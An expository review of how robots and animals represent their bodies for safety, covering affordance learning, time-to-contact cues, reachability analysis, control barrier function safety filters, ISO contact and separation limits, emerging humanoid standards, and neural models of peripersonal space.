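An ecological psychologist can accept this and still deny that people had stored a model of the body. Practice may only have changed how they responded to a given optical ratio, as if the threshold had moved from 0.366 to some other number. Work on infants is consistent with this. Dotov and colleagues report that babies who have learned which slopes they can crawl down make the same mistakes again when they start to walk, and have to relearn the slopes. A general-purpose description of the body ought to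 have carried over at least in part, although some relearning was unavoidable because walking also changes a baby's balance. Ecological psychologists also avoid stored thresholds because, as Dotov and colleagues put it, one would have to imagine a little person inside the head, flipping switches whenever a memorised value comes up. They prefer to model the change from one action to another as a physical system shifting between states, like a fluid that starts to boil.

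What the students retained fits the description of an implicit self-model, which is information about the body that shapes behaviour but is not a separate part that anyone can query. The experiments give no reason to think the students needed more than that. They do show that an implicit self-model requires practice after each change to the body, and that for changes in girth the practice consists of physical contact. This contact is harmless with a wooden doorway, but not when a robot with a new gripper touches a person.

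### How robots learn affordances

Robots have learned affordances by trial since at least 2003. In a common formulation, the robot estimates the probability of an effect given an object and an action, P(E | O, A). Suppose an arm taps a ball 20 times and the ball rolls away 18 times, while a box rolls once in 20 taps. The robot records a probability of 0.90 for the ball and 0.05 for the box. It can use these estimates to predict what a tap will do or to choose an action likely to produce a desired effect. If it describes objects by features such as roundness and size, it can also guess how a ball it has never touched will respond.

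This record doesn't include the arm's length or strength, but both affected every entry. For example, a stronger arm might have made the box slide. Like a reachability map, the record is valid for only one arm, and the robot has to repeat the taps after a change of gripper.

Imagined movements can replace some of the real ones. Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016), in *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, built a wheeled robot that had to tell a passage from a dead end. The obstacles were coloured cylinders about as wide as the robot, in arrangements of up to 3 by 4 metres, and the robot could roll forward 10 centimetres or turn about 15 degrees either way. It learned the necessary predictions in stages:

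- A visual model predicts how each obstacle's place and size in the camera image will change after a movement. The training data came from 120 random drives.
- A tactile model predicts whether the movement will end in a collision.
- A third model proposes the next movement. It learned from short simulations that used the first two, and it favours going straight for as long as possible.

To judge an arrangement, the robot takes one real image and simulates many drives from it, using each predicted view to get the next movement. If any simulated drive gets through, the robot classifies the arrangement as a passage. Otherwise, it classifies it as a dead end. Schenck and colleagues report that the robot reliably distinguished the two.

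The paper presents the method as a replacement for Gibson's "rather vague statements" about how animals detect affordances. The method keeps Gibson's idea that what counts as a passage depends on the observer's size, but it discards direct perception, since the robot gets its answer from a long chain of predictions. The robot's width is implicit in the tactile model, which learned which views come before a bump, so nobody had to enter it. The visual model also learned the robot's actual turning angle, which the builders had wrong. The robot turned 13.7 degrees when they commanded 15.

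Prediction errors grow as the chain gets longer. After 50 steps, the average error in an obstacle's horizontal position was 35.5 pixels in a panorama 1,571 pixels wide, or about 8 degrees. Schenck and colleagues consider this acceptable, and it probably is for telling passages from dead ends. It is more of a concern for safety, because one simulated drive that wrongly shows a clear path is enough for the robot to mistake a dead end for a passage.

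### Hazards that depend on the next action

Recent work applies the idea to risk. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, are concerned with household robots whose instructions are innocent. A glass standing on a worktop endangers nobody until the robot decides to wipe the worktop. A dusty plate is harmless until the robot decides to serve food on it. They call such cases intent-conditioned negative affordances and define them with a simple test:

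h(b, a) = 1 if some safety rule r gives r(b, a) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here b is what the robot believes about the scene and a is the action it is about to take. A rule fires only when both the state and the action match it. The robot must then remove the hazard, for instance by moving the glass, and carry on with the task. Sima and colleagues treat lasting hazards, such as a running tap, separately because the robot must deal with them before it finishes, whatever its next action is.

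Their usage differs from Gibson's, in which a negative affordance exists regardless of anyone's intentions. The two usages are compatible, because a wiping arm could always have knocked the glass over, and the intention determines which of the many possible accidents deserves attention now. Ecological psychologists similarly distinguish affordances from "invitations", the few affordances that are relevant to an animal at the moment and that it notices.

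Sima and colleagues tested the method in simulation on household tasks with 388 hidden risks. The planner was a vision-language model (VLM), which answers in text about images and does not itself move a body. Working alone, a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, dealt with 17.2% of the hazards it had to remove before acting. Making it describe the objects and their positions first did not change this figure, and giving it a structured record of the scene raised it only to 19.2%. Adding rules that link states to actions and guidance on how to remove each hazard raised it to 46.8%. With the larger GPT-4o, the full system raised the figure from 15.4% to 70.9%.

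General warnings worked less well. When the small model received safety tips and had to reason about safety at every step, it dealt with 40.0% of these hazards but completed only 57.6% of its tasks, down from 69.3%. With the full system, it completed 71.3%. The gain therefore came largely from knowing which action makes which state dangerous. A robot can lack this knowledge even if it perceives every object correctly.

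The rules contain almost nothing about the robot's body. They use labels such as "flammable", relations such as "next to" and the actions available to the robot, so they are easy to transfer to a new kitchen or machine. A robot that follows them will move the glass before it wipes the worktop. But the rules don't include the length of its forearm, which affects whether its elbow hits the glass while it reaches for the cloth.

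## Collision risk: distance, time, avoidability and severity

Distance alone is a poor guide to how likely a collision is or how bad it would be. A robot's elbow can safely pass 5 centimetres from a glass if it is moving slowly or moving away. Engineers also need to know how much time is left before contact, whether the robot can still prevent it, and how hard the contact would be. These measures often indicate different levels of risk. For example, a robot can be half a metre from a person and already unable to stop in time, and it can rest a hand on someone's shoulder without doing harm.

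### Time to contact

Time to contact is the time left before an approaching object touches the body if the motion continues unchanged. It equals the distance divided by the closing speed. A single camera measures neither directly, but in the 1970s the psychologist David Lee showed that their ratio can be calculated from the image.

An object of width W at distance D spans a visual angle of about θ = W / D, in radians, as long as the angle is small. If the object approaches head-on at speed v, the angle grows at the rate

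dθ/dt = W v / D²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

τ = θ / (dθ/dt) = D / v

Dividing the angle an object spans by the rate at which that angle grows gives the time to contact, known as tau, because the object's width cancels. An object 0.3 metres wide, 3 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second spans 0.1 radians and grows by 0.167 radians per second, so tau is 0.6 seconds. An object twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast spans the same angle, grows at the same rate and also arrives in 0.6 seconds. An animal or a robot can therefore time its response without knowing the object's size, distance or speed.

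Tau is wrong if the motion changes. The first object has a tau of 0.6 seconds at the start, but it arrives after 0.48 seconds if it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, and stops half a metre short if it brakes at the same rate. Tau also doesn't distinguish a hit from a near miss. An object on a parallel path that will pass one metre to the side still grows in the image, and gives a tau of 0.67 seconds. A person who spreads their arms also widens in the image without coming any closer.

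Slow approaches are hard to measure. Someone half a metre wide, walking towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second from 5 metres away, spans 100 pixels if each pixel covers 0.001 radians. At 30 images per second, that width grows by about one pixel per image. A one-pixel error in the measured growth can halve the estimated time to contact of 3.1 seconds or stretch it to about 50 seconds. Averaging over more images reduces the error but delays the response.

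Another problem is that tau gives the time until an object reaches the robot's camera, not the rest of its body. If the robot is holding a bin half a metre in front of its camera, the first object above hits the bin after 0.5 seconds and the larger, faster one after 0.55. Their images are identical, so no calculation from the image alone can give both times. The robot also needs to know how far the bin sticks out and the object's speed in metres per second.

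Tau works worst as a warning when both parties are moving. *Generalized Regressive Motion* (Chalupka, Dickinson and Perona, 2015) simulated ten fly-sized agents walking in straight lines at constant speed in a 5-centimetre arena. Some agents stopped when another agent's image grew quickly enough, a cue called looming. To avoid 95% of collisions, these agents had to be so sensitive to looming that 75% of their stops were unnecessary.

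A cue based on sideways motion did better. When two agents are on crossing paths, the one that will reach the crossing second sees the other drift towards the centre of its view, and the one that will get there first sees the other drift away from the centre. If each agent stops when it detects an inward drift, the later one gives way. Chalupka and colleagues extended the rule to cover any sideways motion in a cone straight ahead, so it also works for walls. At the same 95% safety, half of the stops were justified. Neither cue requires a distance or a stored body size, so this is some evidence that a simple controller can avoid collisions without an explicit self-model. But a loaded robot can't stop almost instantly the way a walking fly can.

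### When it is too late to brake

Suppose a robot is rolling at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v² / 2a, or 0.5 metres. If its sensors and computer take 0.1 seconds to respond, it travels another 0.2 metres before braking, so it needs 0.7 metres to stop. Now a person steps out 0.6 metres ahead and stands still. The robot is still in free space, touching nothing, but if it can only brake, it cannot avoid hitting the person. It brakes over the last 0.4 metres and hits them at about 0.9 metres per second.

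The time to contact at the moment the person appears is 0.3 seconds. A second robot, creeping along at 0.5 metres per second only 0.15 metres from someone, also has 0.3 seconds, but it can stop within about 0.08 metres. It is closer to the person than the first robot and has the same time left, yet it can avoid the collision. A robot that can only brake is able to stop in time if

D / v ≥ T + v / 2a

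where T is its response delay. The left side is the time to contact, which a camera can estimate through tau. The right side depends on the robot: how slowly it responds, how fast it is going and how well it brakes. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 0.35 seconds of warning. If a heavy load cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.6.

A controller could learn a threshold of 0.35 seconds from experience without storing the delay or the braking rate. Like the walker's fixed ratio for doorways, the threshold would be wrong as soon as the body changed, for instance when the robot picked up a heavy bin.

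Control engineers describe avoidability using sets of states. A state is a list of the numbers needed to predict what happens next, in this case the gap and the robot's speed. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes the failure set, the states that must never occur, from the safe set, the states from which the robot can avoid failure for ever. Many states belong to neither set. The paper's example is a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (Mitchell, 2007) describes such states as "doomed to become unsafe".

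Finding some safe set is easy, so the useful question is how large the set can be. Among stationary obstacles, a robot that is at rest and touching nothing can stay safe by never moving, but it may then be of little use to its buyer. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that left the motorway because they couldn't find a gap large enough to merge safely.

### Computing the doomed states

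Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis finds every doomed state, along with the best way to avoid failure from the others. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a game between two players. The robot tries to avoid failure, and its opponent is everything it does not control, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle. The calculation assumes that the opponent always does the worst it can and can respond instantly to whatever the robot does.

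The outcome of the game is a value function, V. For each state, V is the smallest margin from failure that will ever occur if both players do their best. In the braking example the margin is the gap d, and the only sensible manoeuvre is to brake fully, so V has a simple formula. Leaving out the response delay for the moment,

V(d, v) = d − v² / 2a

V is the gap that will remain once the robot has stopped. At 0.6 metres and 2 metres per second, V is 0.1 metres without the delay. The delay subtracts another 0.2 metres, leaving −0.1 metres, so the state is doomed. All states with negative V are doomed, and the boundary is where V is zero and the robot can just stop in time. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that the states where V is zero or more form the largest possible safe set. Using V therefore restricts the robot's motion no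 more than safety requires.

V also determines what to do. If the robot brakes at a rate u, the gap shrinks at speed v and the speed falls at rate u, so V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −v + v u / a

V falls at 2 metres per second with no braking and stays constant with full braking (u = a), so full braking is the best escape action. For a robot that can also steer, the same calculation shows in which states it should swerve instead.

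Most robots have no such formula for V, so a computer has to find it numerically. It starts from the failure set and works backwards in time, solving the equation

∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of [∇V · f(x, a, b)] = 0

Here a is now the robot's action, b is the disturbance, and f models how the state x changes under both. The gradient ∇V measures how V changes with each state variable. This version finds the states that end in failure at one exact moment. A collision at any time counts as failure, so engineers use a variant that keeps the lowest margin along the whole path. Bansal and colleagues call the resulting set of states that end in failure a backward reachable tube.

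A robot needs more distance to stop safely when a person is moving towards it. At 1.6 metres per second, a person walks 0.96 metres in the 0.6 seconds the robot takes to respond and stop, so the robot needs 1.66 metres instead of 0.7. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, it needs 2.5 metres. The person can also walk into the robot after it has stopped. So if any contact counts as failure, a robot that can only brake has no safe state in front of a person who keeps walking towards it. A designer can avoid this problem by counting contact as failure only while the robot is moving.

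The method assumes that the model f is right, that the disturbances stay within the stated bounds and that the robot's state is known. It also requires a lot of computation. With 100 grid points per variable, the two variables in the braking example, gap and speed, need 10,000 cells. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ cells. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large problems into smaller ones, and other researchers train neural networks to approximate V, in some cases inside a learned world model.

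### Filters that change a command

A safety filter checks a controller's commands and changes any that would lead to harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. This lets engineers train or program the controller for its task and leave safety to the filter. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter exists in principle for any robot whose model is known. It lets through every command except those that would take the robot out of the largest safe set.

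The value function gives such a filter directly. While V is positive, the robot follows its controller, and when V reaches zero, the filter applies the best escape action. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021) calls this least restrictive control. In the braking example, with the person standing still, the robot continues at 2 metres per second until the gap is 0.7 metres, then brakes as hard as it can. The filter intervenes as late as possible, which is efficient but abrupt. A humanoid that slows at 4 metres per second squared has to lean back by about 22 degrees to avoid pitching forward, possibly while holding a bin.

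Control barrier functions make the intervention more gradual. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let h be a function that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. Nagumo's theorem says that the system stays in the set if h never decreases at the boundary. The modern condition extends this to the interior. In its simplest form it is

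dh/dt ≥ −γ h

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. With γ at 2 per second, a margin of 0.5 metres may shrink at up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres at up to 0.2.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_task‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ h

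where u_task is the command from the controller. If that command meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs the closest command that does.

A designer still has to find a suitable h. Ames and colleagues suggest choosing an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, and setting h to the smallest margin that would occur if the robot began it now. Ignoring the delay, hard braking gives h = d − v² / 2a, which equals V because braking is the best escape in this case. If the robot could also swerve, a barrier based on braking alone would still be safe but would make the robot slow down for obstacles it could steer around.

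Putting this h into the condition gives the least braking that the filter allows:

u ≥ a (1 − γ h / v)

With γ = 2 again, a robot moving at 2 metres per second doesn't have to brake when the gap is 1.5 metres. If it is still moving at that speed, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared when the gap is 1 metre, at 3.6 metres per second squared when it is 0.6 metres, and at the full 4 when it is 0.5 metres. This filter intervenes much earlier than the one that switches at the boundary, and the robot slows more gently. A larger γ delays the braking and makes it sharper.

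Barriers can also enforce a contact the robot needs. In a simulation that Ames and colleagues describe, a two-legged robot called DURUS walked over stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. Two barriers kept the moving foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, which guided it down onto the next stone.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. Suppose a designer simplifies the problem by treating speed as the command and the gap d as h. The condition becomes v ≤ γ d. With γ = 4, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second until the gap is 0.5 metres, and then its speed must fall in proportion to the gap. This requires braking at γv, or 8 metres per second squared, which is twice what the brakes can deliver, so the robot hits the person even though the equations guarantee safety. With γ = 2, it starts to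 slow at 1 metre and needs 4 metres per second squared, which the brakes can just deliver. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filters a VLA's motions at the level of joint speeds, and states that its guarantee holds only if the motors follow those speeds closely enough and the cameras never underestimate an obstacle's extent.

The filter also needs current information. In the case where a person steps out at 0.6 metres, a filter that ignores the 0.1-second delay computes a margin of 10 centimetres and commands a braking rate that the robot can achieve, but the true margin is minus 10 centimetres. *Physical AI* says that, besides correct mathematics, a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified bounds on their error, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation has no solution. The optimisation can easily have no solution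 if two people approach a robot from opposite sides, because the command that protects one may endanger the other.

A wheeled robot's natural fallback is to stop, but a legged robot has to keep its balance while stopping. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled robots and a bigger safety risk near people.

Both kinds of filter rely on explicit facts about the robot's body. The braking example needs only a braking rate and a delay, but a filter for an arm has to compute where every part of the arm is and how each joint moves it. Such a model is hard to avoid when safety must be guaranteed, because a guarantee has to apply to a particular body, though neither method proves that a robot without a model must cause harm. Hsu and colleagues point out that every such guarantee holds only under stated operating conditions, and an engineer can check those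 conditions only if they are written down.

### How hard the contact would be

Reachability analysis usually treats all collisions as equal. The robot that needed 0.7 metres to stop and had 0.6 hits the person at 0.9 metres per second, with a fifth of the energy it would have had without braking. The value function counts the collision as a failure with or without braking, although braking may mean the person gets a bruise instead of a broken bone.

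ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. When the robot clamps a body part against something rigid, such as a table, the limit is 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest or hand and 220 on the thigh. The limits double for a brief blow, because the person can recoil, except on the skull and face, where the specification does not permit blows.

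The severity of a contact depends on pressure as well as force, because a small contact area concentrates the force. A force of 140 newtons produces 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a 10-square-centimetre pad, but 280 through a metal corner of half a square centimetre. That is well above the clamping limit for the breastbone, which is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A designer can therefore make an arm safer by rounding its edges, without changing how it moves. The pressure limits come from tests that measured when adult volunteers began to feel pain. They leave most adults some margin before injury, but may not be reliable for children.

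To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models the body part as a mass on a spring. The peak force of a blow is

F = v √(k μ), with μ = m_H m_R / (m_H + m_R)

where v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is its effective mass and m_R is that of the moving part of the robot. For the chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m_H is 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms then produces about 330 newtons for every metre per second of speed. It meets the 280-newton limit for a brief blow to the chest up to about 0.84 metres per second. A 70-kilogram mobile robot that hits someone's chest at 0.9 metres per second produces about 710 newtons, two and a half times the limit, even though it has braked for most of the way.

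These calculations require information that the robot may not have. A detector that draws a box around a person does not show whether the gripper is heading for the person's thigh or face, so a cautious designer has to assume it will hit the most vulnerable body part in the arm's path. The robot's effective mass also changes whenever it picks something up. A humanoid's worst impact may come from a fall rather than a commanded movement. If a rigid robot 1.75 metres tall topples over, pivoting at its feet, its head is moving at about 7 metres per second when it lands. No plausible padding brings that impact within the limits, so a humanoid near people has to avoid falling, or people have to be kept out of the area where it could fall.

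### Keeping a distance

The other approach in ISO/TS 15066, called speed and separation monitoring, is to make sure that a moving robot never touches anyone. The robot may move freely while the person is far enough away and must slow down or stop when they are not. The required distance is

S = v_H (T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C + Z_D + Z_R

The first term is the distance the person can walk towards the robot while it responds and stops, where v_H is the person's speed, T_R the response time and T_S the stopping time. The second is the distance the robot covers at speed v_R before it begins to brake. B is its braking distance. The remaining terms are margins. C allows for how far a hand or arm can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it, Z_D for error in the person's measured position and Z_R for error in the robot's.

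If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to respond and another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows at a steady rate, 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.20 metres for margins gives a total of 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

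The formula is a simple form of the worst-case game described earlier, in which the person is the opponent and contact counts as failure only while the robot is moving. For the robot that travels at 2 metres per second and takes half a second to brake, it gives 1.66 metres again, plus the margins.

More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's movement, so any time the robot saves in responding or stopping shortens the required distance. If a learned controller ran half-second chunks without checking the cameras in between, and had no separate monitor, the response time would rise from 0.1 to as much as 0.6 seconds, and the required distance would grow by up to 1.3 metres, to 2.39 metres. A slower robot also needs less distance, mainly because it stops sooner.

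The distance applies to the nearest dangerous part of the robot, which may be an elbow or the corner of a carried bin. Measuring it therefore requires either a model of the robot's body or an external sensor that can detect both the robot and the person. The formula assumes a stopped robot is no longer dangerous, but a humanoid that stops 1.09 metres from a worker can still fall on them.

### Standards for robots that can fall

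In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and added the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate technical specification for robots working alongside people. These include the contact limits and the separation formula. But the standard was written with robot arms in mind, and it does not solve the problem of a robot falling over.

ISO's proposal for a new standard describes a gap in the existing standards for balancing robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the driverless industrial truck standard (ISO 3691-4) excludes machines that must balance actively, and the service robot standard (ISO 13482) does not cover industrial sites. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) likewise found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing.

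ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for robots "with actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still needs a wider vote and final approval. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not in homes or hospitals, and it doesn't cover robots that a person steers by remote control. A second part will cover how companies install such robots for particular jobs. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the drafting, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule the standard will appear in mid-2028, after Digit 5 starts shipping in 2027. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, which would allow a learned controller, a filter or both.

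Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready. He adds that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. This is a fair warning against treating a collision-avoidance filter as the whole of safety, but people also step out from behind shelves, which a robot's earlier good judgement can't prevent.

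China's industry ministry has drafted a guideline under which the country would draw up 100 or more important humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including separate standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The ninth, on ethical design, would require a robot to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns whether to draft these standards, so they do not yet give manufacturers any limits to design to.

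## The space near the body in animals and robots

Some neurons in a monkey's brain respond both when something touches one part of the body and when the monkey sees something near that part. For example, a neuron might fire when an experimenter strokes the left forearm, and also when a ball comes close to the forearm without touching it. The region in which a ball triggers the neuron moves with the arm, and stays with the arm when only the eyes move. Neuroscientists call such cells peripersonal neurons, after peripersonal space, the space near the body. Objects there draw stronger responses because they could soon touch the body.

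Neurons that respond to objects near an animal's body are found in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) of the parietal lobe, and in area F4 and the polysensory zone of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Some also respond to nearby sounds. Stimulating certain VIP neurons makes the animal adopt a posture that protects one part of its body.

Bertoni, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational models of peripersonal space representation* that keeping the response attached to the arm takes some computation. The image on the retina gives the ball's position relative to the eye, so the brain has to combine it with the direction of the eyes and head and with the arm's posture, which it senses through proprioception. A robot with a camera on its head and a touch sensor on its forearm faces the same task, which engineers usually solve with forward kinematics. The brain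 may not need a separate calculation for this. In an earlier study, Bertoni and others built an artificial neural network with random connections and strengthened the connections between units that were active together. The network developed arm-centred responses even when it received the arm's posture as joint angles, without any part of it holding the ball's position in converted coordinates.

Such neurons are known only from primates, although Bertoni and colleagues expect many other animals to have something similar. Mice have a related mechanism. Xiao, Severson and colleagues recorded neurons in awake mice as a wall moved past their whiskers (*Peri-head distance coding in the mouse brainstem*). Some neurons fired more the closer the wall was to the face. Others fired only when it was at a particular distance. For some, this was 23 millimetres, near the tips of the longest whiskers, according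 to the McGovern Institute. A whisker has to touch the wall first, so the signal warns only of contact with the face.

### From a bubble to graded fields

In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018) argue that the data never supported a definite edge to peripersonal space, though scientists have often drawn it as a bubble with one. That picture predates most of the neural recordings. In the 1950s the zoologist Heini Hediger described a "flight zone" around wild animals, which flee from anything that enters it. The anthropologist Edward Hall later divided the space around people into zones that end at 45 centimetres, 1.2 metres and 3.6 metres.

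In most of the neurons, firing falls off gradually with distance. Researchers picked a cut-off, such as the midpoint of a fitted curve, and reported it as the size of the space. The cut-off hides how much the neurons vary. About 5% of the neurons recorded in the ventral premotor cortex respond to things beyond arm's reach, sometimes as far as the end of the room, and some VIP neurons respond more to an object 20 centimetres away than to one 5 centimetres away.

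These responses also depend on more than distance. About 80% of VIP neurons respond more than twice as strongly to movement in their preferred direction, and a few prefer objects that are moving away. Some neurons respond more to a snake than to an apple. In people, walking, using a tool or hearing a frightening sound can all strengthen responses to objects that are no closer than before. Researchers have often concluded from such results that peripersonal space expands, or that "far becomes near". Bufacchi and Iannetti call this reasoning circular, because things other than nearness also strengthen the response, so a stronger response doesn't show that the brain treats the object as near.

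They propose replacing the bubble with a set of graded fields. A field, as in physics, assigns a value to every point in space. Each response has its own field, and the value at a point reflects how relevant it is to take some action that would create or avoid contact with an object there. They give the example of a person facing a crocodile. If there is a tree to climb, climbing becomes more relevant as the crocodile gets closer, unless the crocodile is between the person and the tree, in which case running is better. If there is no tree, climbing has no field. The crocodile can be the same distance away in all three cases.

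A reaction-time experiment gives the idea some support. People pressed a button when they felt a touch on the hand, face or chest while a sound moved towards or away from them. Nearby approaching sounds sped up the response at all three places, but nearby receding sounds sped it up only at the hand. People can grab at a receding object with a hand but can do little about it with the face or chest. A possible objection is that some responses still grow stronger as an object gets nearer, even when a transparent screen makes contact impossible. Bufacchi and Iannetti answer that a fast defensive response has to start before slower parts of the brain can take the screen into account, so it sometimes produces a useless movement, such as ducking from something in a film.

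The separation distance in ISO/TS 15066 fits the older view of the space near the body as a bubble, although this bubble's size depends on speed. Control barrier functions are closer to a graded field because their constraints tighten gradually.

### How rewards for contact produce a field

*Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, by Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, turned the proposal into a calculation. The calculation assumes that contact with objects brings an animal reward or punishment, and that the animal acts to get as much reward as it can. The fields then follow from ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* (Iannetti Lab, 2025).

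The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

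Suppose a piece of fruit falls towards a hand one cell at a time, the hand can only stay where it is, and contact brings a reward of 1. All estimates begin at zero. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the value of staying put develops like this:

| Fruits so far | Fruit one cell away | Two cells away | Three cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
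| Very many | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The first fruit changes only the value of the cell next to the hand, because only the last step brought a reward. The second fruit passes part of that value one cell back, and later fruits spread it further. This produces a field of values that is highest at the hand and fades with distance, although the learner started with no information about where the hand was or that distance mattered.

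The same rule produces other properties of the neurons. If the fruit falls two cells per step, its value at four cells is 0.80 instead of 0.51, so the field reaches further for fast objects. If the hand can also move left or right, fruit that would have missed the hand gains value, and the field widens. A tool that can collect the reward at its tip extends the field to the tip, but only after practice.

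Contact with a snake gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. If the hand can move aside, staying put lowers the expected reward only when the snake is in the last cell before contact, because the hand still has time to move when the snake is further away. If the snake moves two cells per step, staying put lowers the expected reward in the last two cells. In this small world, the field for a threat therefore covers the positions from which the learner must act immediately. The field's edge is less sharp when the snake's path is uncertain.

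Q spreads backwards from contact, like the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, but it is learned from experience rather than computed from a model of the robot. It also averages over what usually happens instead of assuming the worst, so it cannot guarantee safety against a rare threat such as a fast snake.

Bufacchi and colleagues fitted the model to data from 21 published experiments by 8 research groups, including the firing of monkey neurons and human reaction times. They also trained artificial neural networks to control a limb and a face at once. Some units came to respond to objects near the limb and others to objects near the face, and the limb units' responses moved with the limb. The share of units whose responses depended on proximity rose from 28% to 68% with depth in the network. When the networks had to catch some objects and avoid others, separate groups of units formed for the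 two tasks, especially where successive layers became narrower. The monkey brain has a similar division between areas for defence and areas for reaching and grasping.

Bufacchi and colleagues trained a network only to reach for objects that brought a reward. A weighted sum of the activity in its later layers quite accurately recovered the values that a second network had learned for avoiding threats. Another weighted sum gave the probability that an object would hit the body within three time steps, even though the network had learned from only one step at a time. A network trained to reach can therefore contain most of what is needed to predict an impact, without a part dedicated to that prediction. Finding the right weights still takes examples of hits and misses, and the result comes from a world of a few cells with a very simple body.

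### Does the brain compute values?

Jean-Paul Noel and Andrea Serino, neuroscientists who build rival models, responded to the 2018 proposal in a 2019 letter, *High Action Values Occur Near Our Body*. The title suggests why the theories are hard to tell apart. If the most valuable actions mostly involve nearby things, value and nearness will usually predict the same response.

Both also co-wrote the 2025 review by Bertoni and colleagues, which gives a different account, in which the system learns regularities in how sights, sounds and touches follow one another and uses them to predict contact. The sight of a distant ball approaching tends to precede a touch by a certain delay, so they expect to find neurons tuned to such delays as well as to distances. They would rename peripersonal space "peripersonal spacetime".

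Their main reason for caution about the 21 experiments is that other models reproduce many of the same findings. In the value model, faster objects trigger responses from further away. The same happens in a model by Noel and colleagues, in which neurons respond less when a slow object keeps stimulating them, and in one by Straka and colleagues, in which the learner is less certain where a fast object will go. An artificial network has so many adjustable parameters that fitting known results is weaker evidence for it than correctly predicting new ones. The value model predicts that neurons with larger fields should respond more strongly to faster objects, but this had not been tested when the review appeared.

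A competing model by Magosso and colleagues learns only from signals that occur together. It predicted that people wouldn't need to use a tool to extend the responses, and that touching the hand in time with a distant sound should be enough. An experiment on healthy volunteers confirmed this, with an effect very similar to that of real tool use. Defenders of the value account can reply that the touch acts as the reward, but then the action explains little of the effect.

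The value model also makes simplifications that matter here. It represents the hand's position as a single number, chooses from a fixed list of movements, and uses the probability of detecting a stimulus as a stand-in for reaction time. Commenting on the review, Tucciarelli and Longo (2026) warn more generally that computational models don't always learn the way humans and other animals do.

Pagliara points out in a student thesis that studies of these neurons had recorded single cells in restrained monkeys while an experimenter presented the stimuli. That is an odd way to test a theory about choosing actions. Plain distance also seems to be available in the same part of the brain. Caziot, Fathkhani and Bremmer (2025), in *Coding of egocentric distance in the macaque ventral intraparietal area*, found that an object's distance from the observer can be read from the combined activity of groups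 of VIP neurons. This finding fits either account.

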